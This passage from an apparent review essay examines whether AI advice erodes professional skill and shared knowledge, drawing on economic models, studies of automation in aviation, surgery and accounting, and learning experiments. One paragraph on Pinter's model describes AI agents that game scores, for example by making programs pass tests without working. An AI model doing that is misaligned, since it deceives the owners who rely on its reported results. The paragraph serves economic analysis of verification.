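Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. The threshold is 4. When very little knowledge is left, halving the stock cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If the elasticity is 2, people only halve their effort, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. If the elasticity is 6, effort falls to an eighth and the stock keeps shrinking.

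With an elasticity below 4, the community always settles at one positive level of knowledge, though better AI lowers that level. Above 4, there can be two stable outcomes, one with a lot of general knowledge and one with none. The community reaches the high outcome only if it starts above a tipping point between the two. As AI advice becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge disappears wherever the community started.

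Acemoglu and colleagues prove these results but give no numerical example. The table shows what the equations give for illustrative values: an elasticity of 5, Y₀ = 0.5, λ = 3, k = 40, Σ² = 1, and a decision worth 1 if the doctor gets both kinds of knowledge right and 0 otherwise. Accuracy here is the chance that a doctor who makes no effort judges the patient correctly. The other columns show long-run results for a community that starts with a lot of knowledge.

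| Accuracy | Effort (no AI = 100) | Chance of having the general facts right | Value of decisions minus cost of effort (no AI = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (no AI) | 100 | 63% | 100 |
| 59% | 51 | 60% | 105 |
| 63% | 28 | 56% | 103 |
| 66% | 8 | 47% | 91 |
| 68% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Moderately accurate advice makes this community better off, because the effort it saves outweighs the loss of knowledge. The community is best off when accuracy is about 60%. At the 67% threshold, doctors still have the general facts right about 36% of the time, but with slightly better advice that chance eventually falls to zero. No doctor would choose worse advice, because each gains from better advice at any given stock of general knowledge, and the loss comes from what other doctors did not learn and pass on.

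This is the argument for limiting the precision of AI advice. A regulator could require developers to add random error to the advice to keep its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. If general knowledge had already fallen below the tipping point, a cap might come too late, so Acemoglu and colleagues propose a temporary ban on the advice while people rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent cap. They judge policies by average welfare over an unlimited future, so harm during a ban of any finite length, such as worse care for patients, does not affect their assessment.

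In the model, better sharing of what people learn always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely. Its protection is limited, though, because in very large communities each tenfold increase in size adds only the same fixed amount to the AI precision that the community can withstand without collapse. Compulsory training also helps. Where professions require it, AI erodes shared knowledge without eliminating it, according to MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model for general readers.

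#### Does the result survive other assumptions?

Acemoglu and colleagues examine three changes to the model. In one, AI also helps people pool what they know, in addition to advising them. General knowledge still disappears when the AI is very accurate, unless pooling improves exponentially with the AI's precision. The required exponential rate is higher when effort is more elastic.

People might also be able to investigate their own cases less without reducing their contribution to general knowledge by the same proportion. For example, if halving their effort cut that contribution by only 29%, the elasticity threshold would rise from 4 to 8.

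The third change lets AI produce general knowledge itself, through synthetic data. This is most plausible in games, formal proofs and the search for algorithms, where a computer can test whether an answer is right. A constant supply of such knowledge keeps the stock above zero even if people make no effort. More accurate advice still lowers the stock, and more synthetic data raises it. But this version of the model holds the supply of synthetic data fixed while the advice improves. A more capable AI would probably give more accurate advice and also produce more synthetic data, so the stock could go up or down.

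Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, raise this as one of their main objections. They point to AlphaFold, whose predicted protein structures are general knowledge that any biologist can use. They add that AI can help a clinician turn a difficult case into a published report, so each hour of effort contributes more to the profession. In their simplified version of the model, AI's own output of general knowledge grows with its accuracy, and the collapse can disappear.

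Kallel and El Louadi's other main objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity. At the dividing line of 4, people cut their effort by about a third when the reward for it falls by 10%. They expect doctors, lawyers and engineers to react less strongly, because licensing, liability and reputation give them other reasons to keep learning. They suggest measuring how much people contribute to public sources as AI tools reach different workplaces at different times. They also consider the cap unrealistic, because no developer wants to make its product worse and a regulator would struggle to define accuracy.

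The best available evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. This fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company documents, and a fall in public questions does not show that they know less.

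The model assumes that case knowledge is useless by itself, which makes even perfect advice about a patient worthless in the end. In reality, a doctor who has forgotten the pathology can still follow a correct instruction to prescribe a drug, but cannot tell when the instruction is wrong. No one in the model is in that position, because its users know exactly how reliable the AI is and give its advice the right weight. The model therefore shows how a profession could lose the knowledge that checking requires, even without automation bias, but not how many errors would get through as a result.

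### When buyers have enough reason to check

Markets do not always provide too little checking. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to raising a score that the owners do not value. For example, an agent might get a program to pass its tests without making it work. Owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, to make diversion less rewarding for the agent.

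Each owner decides how much verification to buy assuming that wages will stay the same. But when all owners verify more, their firms do more useful work, compete for the same workers and push wages up. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, so the agents resume some of their diversion. The owners therefore get less improvement than they paid for. If diversion harms no other firm, welfare would rise if all owners cut verification slightly.

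The result becomes ambiguous when diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy, such as a failure in software that many firms share. Each owner's verification then protects other firms, as Catalini and colleagues argue, and owners may buy too much verification or too little. Pinter still finds that welfare rises if firms shift a little spending from AI capacity to verification. The model has no shared tools or published findings, and its verification requires no scarce experts, so it leaves out two of the main reasons to expect a shortage of verification.

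*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models an assessor who can invest in the capacity to verify AI-assisted signals and an AI provider that adapts in response. Depending on conditions, the assessor may add capacity that leaves society worse off, or add none when society would gain from more. Added capacity can be harmful partly because stricter verification can lead others to spend more on their signals.

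Individual firms also have reasons of their own to keep experts. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, studies when it pays to distinguish work based on long human learning from cheap generated work. The rule is roughly that inspection is worthwhile when

g·Δq ≥ c

where g is how reliably the inspection tells good work from bad, Δq is the difference in value between them, and c is the cost of inspecting one item. With a reliability of 0.6 and a difference of 500, an inspection is worth up to 300. Cao finds that doctors still review AI-written notes because a mistake can injure a patient, and that lawyers check AI-written briefs because courts punish those who do not.

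Inspection fails the test more easily when there are many items and most are worthless. About 20% of the security reports submitted in 2025 to cURL, an open-source software project, were AI-generated, and only about 5% of all reports were valid. People who send a bad report pay nothing for the time volunteers spend on it. The project's maintainer considered ending the cash rewards for reports.

Catalini and colleagues think checking could become a firm's main competitive advantage. When every firm can buy similar AI, customers will pay more to a firm that guarantees its results, and the firm needs experts to know which results it can safely guarantee. They expect the best experts to gather in a few large firms that can afford to cover the failures. Smaller buyers might then be priced out. If pay rises faster than skill, an expert who is twice as skilled and checks in half the time might earn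 2.8 times as much an hour, so each check would cost about 40% more.

Experts have a conflict of interest. Each correction earns them a wage now but may become training data that lets AI take over their work later. A single expert who refused would lose the wage and barely slow the automation, so Catalini and colleagues expect most to keep supplying corrections.

All these give firms more reason to employ experts than to train them. A law firm that fears punishment for a false citation can hire a lawyer whom another firm trained. Higher pay for experts would encourage some firms to train their own, if they could keep the people they trained or recover the cost by paying them less during training, as in the apprenticeship models. Without such training, Cao expects the number of evaluators to shrink and the cost of each check to rise, until checking is no longer worth its cost even in some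 fields where it is now.

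## Evidence from earlier automation: pilots, surgeons and accountants

Economic models require an assumption about how quickly people lose a skill when a machine does the work they used to do. Factories, airlines, hospitals and accounting offices automated skilled work years before generative AI existed, and researchers have studied what happened to the people who remained responsible for that work.

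### Bainbridge's paradox

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, who watched the machine and took over when something went wrong. Taking over in an emergency demands more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, but the operator no longer got to practice by running it day to day.

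An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner again, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading means a fault or a clumsy correction. Finding the fault takes knowledge of the process, which people recall best when they use it often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, because operators learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result. The people monitoring the automated plants of 1983 had once run them by hand, and she warned that nobody could expect later generations to have the same skills.

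After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is in a poor position to judge those decisions. Bainbridge thought the operator could at most decide whether the result looked acceptable.

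She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulators if that was impractical. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and to make decisions by methods and at a speed that people could follow, even if that made the systems less efficient. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice. The night shift at one automated plant switched to manual control unless managers were present, apparently because they wanted the practice.

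### Which flying skills lasted

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and examples. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested part of it on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. All had learned to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, but just two still practised this even occasionally.

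The pilots could still fly well by hand. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 4 times out of 48 with the autopilot on. Without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer, they did so 7 times out of 48, a difference that could easily be chance. They did worst when abandoning a landing and climbing away with partial automation. Steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 without those aids. Casner and colleagues attributed the errors to the pace of the manoeuvre, but that does not explain why pilots did better with less help.

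Navigation was much weaker. When the pilots lacked the computer that normally tracks the aircraft along its route, only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error. Nearly all could still tune the old radio beacons and fly to one, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Four never began a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the published minimum altitude.

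Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| What failed | Pilots who noticed a problem | Pilots who compared other instruments | Pilots who identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
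| All airspeed indicators | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots usually had little difficulty noticing a problem. All five who failed to look at a working altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the eleven who looked. When the airspeed indicators failed, comparing them didn't help because they all showed the same wrong speed. Half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times during this failure. Pilots who had practised with puzzling readings in their regular training did no better, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

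About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow the computer's work in their heads. But less attentive pilots might make more errors whatever their habits with automation, and a correlation among 16 people cannot show which explanation is right.

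Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so the decline in their skills is an inference. Casner's team summarises an older experiment that supports it, in which Mengelkoch and colleagues (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues add that hand-flying skill lasts only if pilots first learn it thoroughly, so their result may not hold for pilots who do less hand-flying in training.

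### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the autopilot of an Air France Airbus disconnected over the Atlantic, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed until it stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

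France's air accident investigator, the BEA, found in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) that neither co-pilot had trained in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning. They had never learned high-altitude handling, so this was never-skilling rather than deskilling. The BEA also concluded that training practices limited pilots' ability to acquire or maintain basic flying skills, and an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots handled aircraft poorly.

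The crew also received misleading cues in the cockpit. No message warned them that the speed readings disagreed, and the flight director may have encouraged the co-pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell very low, so lowering the nose, the right response, could set it off again, and raising the nose could silence it. Crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as false, and the BEA thought other crews might also fail to react. The accident supports Bainbridge's warning about taking over in an emergency, but given these other factors, it cannot show how much of the failure came from reliance on the autopilot.

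In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of corporate manslaughter over a 2009 crash. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court named inadequate pilot training among the known risks that the companies should have addressed sooner. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that each company received the maximum fine of €225,000 and that both said they would appeal. A fine that small, imposed seventeen years after the crash, would not by itself give an airline much financial reason to train its pilots better.

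### Rules that make pilots practise

Regulators can require practice. The US rule *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* (eCFR) bars airlines from using a pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. A pilot who misses the deadline must make three more under a check pilot's supervision, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure. Simulator landings count, and Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes meeting the requirement in a simulator as routine for relief pilots on international flights.

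The 90-day rule requires pilots to keep up a minimum of practice at taking off and landing. It does not require them to navigate without the computer or work out why an instrument looks wrong, the skills Casner's pilots found hardest.

Another American rule, the eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots*, requires airlines to train every pilot, in an advanced simulator, to fly by hand without reliable airspeed, the failure that the Air France crew faced. The full list in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 121.423 Pilots* (2022) also includes slow flight, instrument departures and arrivals flown by hand, and recovery from dangerous aircraft positions. In Europe, the BEA recommended compulsory regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude.

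*Flightpath Management* (2022), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, advises airlines to identify suitable opportunities for pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights, so that they stay proficient. This is close to Bainbridge's idea of a period of manual control in each shift. The FAA lists the guidance as active, but it is not legally binding.

Pilots can learn the correct response to a failure from scheduled practice without learning to recognise when they need it. The BEA noticed that pilots in simulator training more or less know which failure is coming, so it recommended building surprise into the exercises.

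### Robotic surgery and the trainee's hands

Even a machine that makes no decisions can reduce how much practice beginners get. The management researcher Matthew Beane spent two years observing open and robotic surgery at five sites, then interviewed people at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In *Shadow Learning* (2019), he describes how trainees in open surgery learn by helping. The senior surgeon needs help to hold back tissue, cut and stitch, and trainees take on more of the operation as they improve. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon can control the instruments from a console without the trainee's help. Letting a trainee take the controls slows the operation, so trainees spend most of it watching.

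Only a minority of the trainees in robotic surgery became competent. These trainees specialised in it early, at the expense of the general training they were supposed to get, and rehearsed extensively with simulators and recorded operations. They found opportunities to operate near the limit of their ability with little supervision, although hospital policy called for more. Hospitals did not forbid or punish any of this.

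These methods would be hard to recommend to everyone, because patients bear the risk when a trainee struggles without supervision. Beane also warned that the methods produced overly specialised surgeons and too few experts to meet demand. His observations and interviews are better evidence of how trainees found opportunities to practise than of exactly how skilled they became.

These hospitals kept their trainees, who still attended operations but did much less during them. As in Catrinescu's model, the problem would not have shown up in a count of junior staff.

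### Accountants without their software

In 2018, information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues published a study of accountants who had used the same non-AI automated system for more than a decade. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the accountants found once the system was gone that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. They had little chance to notice this while the software was producing the accounts.

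This case is closer to professional knowledge work than flying is, but it involved a single group of accountants. They had to produce the work themselves, so the result does not show whether they could still recognise a wrong entry made by the software. People may also relearn a forgotten routine fairly quickly with instructions and some practice.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The accounting software and the autopilot did fixed tasks, so an employer could list the skills at risk and schedule practice in each. A lawyer, by contrast, may use generative AI for research, drafting and advice on strategy. Rinta-Kahila calls generative AI the first technology to automate various kinds of thinking and interpretation long considered uniquely human. A rule requiring lawyers to practice their skills would have to specify which of these they need to keep. But lawyers can choose to do some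 tasks without AI, which may preserve the kinds of skills that the accountants lost.

Working with AI is mostly reasoning, which Casner's pilots found hard. If their results apply to other professions, doctors will need to practise diagnosis more often than surgeons need to practise stitching. But flying an unfamiliar approach without a computer is very different from reviewing a diagnosis, and a study of 16 pilots is too small to show how often a doctor would need to practise.

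The cases also differ in time pressure. The Air France aircraft left its safe range of flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, whereas a lawyer checking a brief usually has hours or days and can look up a forgotten rule. Much of what Bainbridge wrote about sudden takeovers therefore applies only weakly to office work. Her point about later generations applies more strongly, because a person must know enough to recognize when something needs looking up.

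A more serious difference is how visible the failures are. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm, and the accountants knew their software was gone, but AI errors rarely meet Bainbridge's requirement that systems fail obviously. Casner's altimeter test is a closer match to AI, because the instrument displayed a plausible wrong number and nothing warned the pilot. Most pilots strayed from their altitude even though they had noticed a problem and had a working altimeter in the cockpit. Checking a second airspeed indicator did not help, because it had the same fault as the first. A second AI system may likewise share the first one's faults.

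Beane's finding applies most directly to AI, because it depends on whether experts need their trainees' help. A law partner who can finish a case with an AI system needs a junior less, just as the surgeon at the console needed a trainee less. The accountants' experience also applies. An employer cannot detect a loss of skill while the system is running, but it can switch the system off for a while and measure how well its staff perform without it, as researchers have done with AI in colonoscopy.

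Aviation's practice rules would be harder to copy in other professions. In each country, one regulator can ground pilots who have not practised, and landings are easy to count. Doctors and lawyers need licences, but many scientists and policy analysts do not, and it is less obvious what a regulator should count as a diagnosis or a legal argument done without AI. Practising on real work may also be riskier. A pilot who flies by hand on a clear day adds little risk, but a doctor who switches off a useful AI system may miss a disease it would have found. Anyone proposing practice rules for other professions therefore has to decide how much of the practice can use simulated or past cases, where a mistake harms nobody.

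## Experiments on whether people learn a skill when AI helps them

Casner's pilots had learned to fly by hand before automation took over most of their flying. Beginners who have AI from their first day lack that earlier practice. Researchers can study them by randomly assigning learners to practise with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without AI. With enough participants, a large difference between the groups' scores is unlikely to come from differences in talent.

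The researchers need that final test because good work during practice is weak evidence of learning. The junior analysts' memos, for example, look the same with or without AI help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) draws on a long-standing distinction in psychology between performance, what a learner can do during practice, and learning, what the learner can still do later and in changed conditions. Practice that feels harder often produces more lasting learning, because recalling a rule, noticing a mistake and correcting it are part of how a skill forms. An assistant that takes over those steps makes practice easier but may make it less useful for learning.

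People's results with AI help can be a misleading guide to how well they perform alone. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a board game with AI advice and 100 played without it. The advised players finished with 27 of the 64 discs on average, compared with 22 for the others, but had no reliable advantage once they played alone. Players who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). After playing alone, the advised players still rated their own success higher than the others did.

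### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied people learning an unfamiliar code library, which working software engineers often have to do. A library is a collection of ready-made code, and this one, Trio, helps a program written in Python do several things at once. All 52 participants had more than a year's experience with Python, over half had programmed for at least seven years, and none had used Trio.

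Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, a timer that keeps printing while other functions run and a program that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas they had just used.

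The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works and where Shen held a fellowship. Anthropic and Fan both describe the AI group as scoring 17% lower, but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

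The gap was widest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code, the part of the quiz closest to checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so other researchers need to repeat it. They attribute the gap to people without AI getting more practice with errors. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, and the median AI user ran into one. Some of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas the quiz tested. Participants who typed out the AI's code instead of pasting it took longer but scored about the same on the quiz.

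Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six styles.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
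| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Those who relied on the AI to do their checking scored worst and were the slowest. But the participants chose these styles themselves, so stronger programmers may have asked better questions and would have scored well anyway. The highest score in the table also comes from just two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not establish that the style caused the score.

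Keeping the comparison group away from AI was difficult. In one early pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin moved to another recruitment service and checked screen recordings. In an experiment without such checks, secret AI use in the comparison group could hide a loss of learning.

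Users also had to do more themselves with GPT-4o in a chat window than with current coding agents, which can write and run a whole program from one request. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that students working with such agents could finish tasks without understanding the code. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further.

### Fractions, school mathematics and logic puzzles

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments and analysed the results of 1,058. Participants solved fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 or answered questions about a text. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which already had the solution to each problem, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone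 three more problems to do alone. The whole session took about 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct alone, after practice with AI | Correct alone, after practice without AI | Skipped, with AI earlier / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% / 1% |

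The gap between the groups with and without AI in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while weak participants with AI could avoid exclusion by copying answers. In the second version, they tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

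Liu and colleagues treat skipping a problem as a sign of giving up, because wrong answers carried no penalty. They suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. The difference in skipping was clear in the first and third experiments, but could have been due to chance in the second. Participants also had little reason to persist, since their pay did not depend on their answers.

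In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints got 76%, and the comparison group got 77%. The 37 people who said they had left the AI alone got 89%, although they and the comparison group had both practised without help. They must therefore have differed in some way from the average participant, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. The people who chose hints may have differed too, so their score does not establish that hints protect learning.

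Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning the kind of help at random, as Bastani and colleagues (2025) did with about 1,000 high-school mathematics pupils. By Fan's account, pupils with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. (The 17% is a relative difference, unlike the 17-point gap between the programmers.) Another group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice scores were 127% higher than those of pupils without AI, but their exam scores were not detectably different. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) cautions against reading this as a gain in learning.

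Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied how many points people lost for using AI help. They analysed data from 124 adults who used five clues to put six objects in order, first alone, then for 20 minutes under one of three conditions, then alone again. One group had no help in the middle period. The other two could have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object, which deducted 0.1 or 0.18 from the one point they earned for solving a puzzle. People asked for help about twice as often when the deduction was smaller, although the statistical evidence even for this difference was weak.

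All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly, gaining 1.95 objects a minute without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. We would expect this pattern if help replaced practice, but the difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups passes only a lenient statistical test. At the end the groups were equally accurate, though the cheap-help group took 112 seconds a puzzle and the no-help group took 92. A person with plenty of time might therefore have lost nothing that mattered.

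How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved. The share of time they spent working before asking weakly predicted it, but they chose that themselves as well. Wu and colleagues also predicted each person's final speed from their speed in the middle period. People who had used the AI were slower at the end than predicted.

### Trials that found no loss, or a gain

Contractor and Reyes found the opposite of Shen and Tamkin. Fan reports that in their supervised experiment with 211 people, those given an AI assistant later did better without it than people who had not had one, by 0.27 standard deviations. That is enough to move an average learner from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. Most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked for explanations, while those who had the AI write text for them lost their advantage when the AI was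 taken away. Here, too, participants chose how to use the AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes other trials in which AI did no detectable harm:

- In a 2023 trial, 69 children and teenagers learned to program over ten sessions. Those with OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, did far better during training. On a test without it they scored 61%, and the others 63%. A week later the Codex group may have been slightly better at modifying code.
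- At the University of Nottingham, 572 students studied Esperanto for about 35 minutes and then took an unaided exam with money at stake. Students with ChatGPT attempted fewer practice questions but did about as well as those without it.

A trial with 69 learners could easily miss a moderate loss. The Nottingham trial is big enough to rule out a loss as large as the one Shen and Tamkin measured, at least for a short language lesson. Written advice on how to learn with ChatGPT made no difference in the Nottingham trial. In another trial, however, guided use raised scores by 0.86 standard deviations, while unguided use had almost no effect.

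AI built for teaching has done better. Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with active-learning classes in university physics, and students learned more from the tutor, at least when tested straight afterwards. In a trial with 968 people by Kumar and colleagues (2026), participants practised responding to others with empathy themselves, while the AI assessed, corrected and guided their attempts, much as a supervisor does in an apprenticeship. According to Fan, they improved by 0.98 standard deviations.

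### AI in the teaching of residents

Medical residents are more like the experts who would check AI's work than schoolchildren are. *ChatGPT-4o with faculty guidance outperforms AI-only and traditional learning in ultrasonography training* (Hong, Huang and Gao, 2026) and *Multi-view AI output variability as a teaching resource in a micro-course* (Fu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) each report a trial with ultrasound residents. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews two more trials, by Lyu and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2025). All four trials found some benefit.

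| Trial | Residents | Use of AI | Expert teachers | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 45 | ChatGPT-4o for self-study, an hour a day | One hour a week for one of the two AI groups | 3 weeks, with no later test | Out of 150: 128 with AI and teacher, 120 with AI alone, 111 with textbooks and websites |
| Fu and colleagues | 52 | Class discussion of the AI's conflicting readings | The same teacher led both groups | One 90-minute class, with a test 4 weeks later | Out of 20: 14.2 with AI and 12.5 without straight after, then 12.5 and 11.7 |
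| Lyu | 12 | Diagnostic software in practice cases | Taught a separate group | Tested after training | Out of 100: 52 with AI, 54 with an expert, 38 with self-study |
| Chen | Several hospitals | AI-assisted training | Compared with specialty training and conventional training | 18 months | AI-assisted and specialty training both beat conventional training |

In Hong's trial, residents who had ChatGPT alone did not score significantly higher overall than those who had textbooks. Residents who had ChatGPT and tutorials with a teacher did, but no group had the tutorials without ChatGPT, so the tutorials may explain the result. The exam was mostly text. The three groups did not differ significantly on the image questions, of which ChatGPT answered only 47% correctly.

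Fu and colleagues used an AI's inconsistency to teach residents to rate thyroid lumps. Their software rated each view of a lump separately, and its ratings of the same lump sometimes differed. The teacher had residents compare the views, work out why the ratings differed, choose the most representative view and defend a final rating of their own. These residents did clearly better than conventionally taught residents straight after the class, but four weeks later the gap had shrunk enough that it could have been chance. The AI class also got extra instruction in comparing views, so Fu and colleagues credit the course as a whole rather than the AI's inconsistent ratings.

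These trials are consistent with the experiments in which AI reduced learning. Hong's and Fu's residents used AI to study, with no patients waiting for a report, whereas the programmers were told to finish as fast as they could. Lyu's result suggests that software could substitute for some expert teaching where teachers are scarce, but the evidence is weak because the trial had only 12 residents in three groups.

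### Evidence over months and years

Among the randomised trials that reported a loss, Barcaui (2025) had the longest follow-up, giving 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Fan reports that students who had unrestricted use of a chatbot while studying scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way.

For longer periods, researchers have to do without random assignment. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) examined ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph, which are harder to give to one. In the three years after ChatGPT appeared, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests,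 the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, again relative to graph problems. For students who had previously got 70% right, that would mean a drop to about 64%, although the margin of error runs from almost no drop to a drop to about 57%.

Rismanchian and colleagues could not see which students used AI. But the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose on unsupervised tests, which weaker students or a changed curriculum would not easily explain. Strömberg and colleagues (2026) studied 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and found a similar split, with higher homework scores and lower closed-book exam scores after pupils took up AI. Both results fit Bastani and colleagues' findings. However, both concern coursework, and a student who cheats on homework has different reasons for using AI than a junior lawyer with a deadline.

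### Testing whether people can check

Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks and involved students, online volunteers or people new to the task. None shows what five years of AI-assisted residency would do to a radiologist. They also provide little evidence on whether experts lose a skill, which would have to come from studies of working doctors. The people without AI mostly practised alone. Shen and Tamkin note that they did not compare AI with help from another person, which an apprentice would otherwise get.

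In most of the tests, people also did a task rather than judging someone else's work. Osano's differential equation example showed that a student may be able to check an answer without being able to produce it. Shen and Tamkin's questions about errors come closer to testing checking, as does part of Fu's trial, in which residents committed to a rating, saw the AI's rating, and had to justify any disagreement. Residents from the AI class tied their reasons more closely to the image, but Fu and colleagues scored the quality of those reasons, which does not show how often the residents caught the AI's mistakes. In Wu's and Liu's experiments, the AI gave correct answers, so participants had no mistakes to catch.

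Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, proposes an experiment that would measure later checking directly. It concerns people who judge whether claims are true, as fact-checkers do. After an initial test, chance assigns them to one of four kinds of practice:

- The AI gives its verdict and explanation before they judge the claim.
- The AI shows them evidence and requires an initial judgement before it reveals its verdict.
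- They check similar claims without AI.
- They spend the same time on something unrelated.

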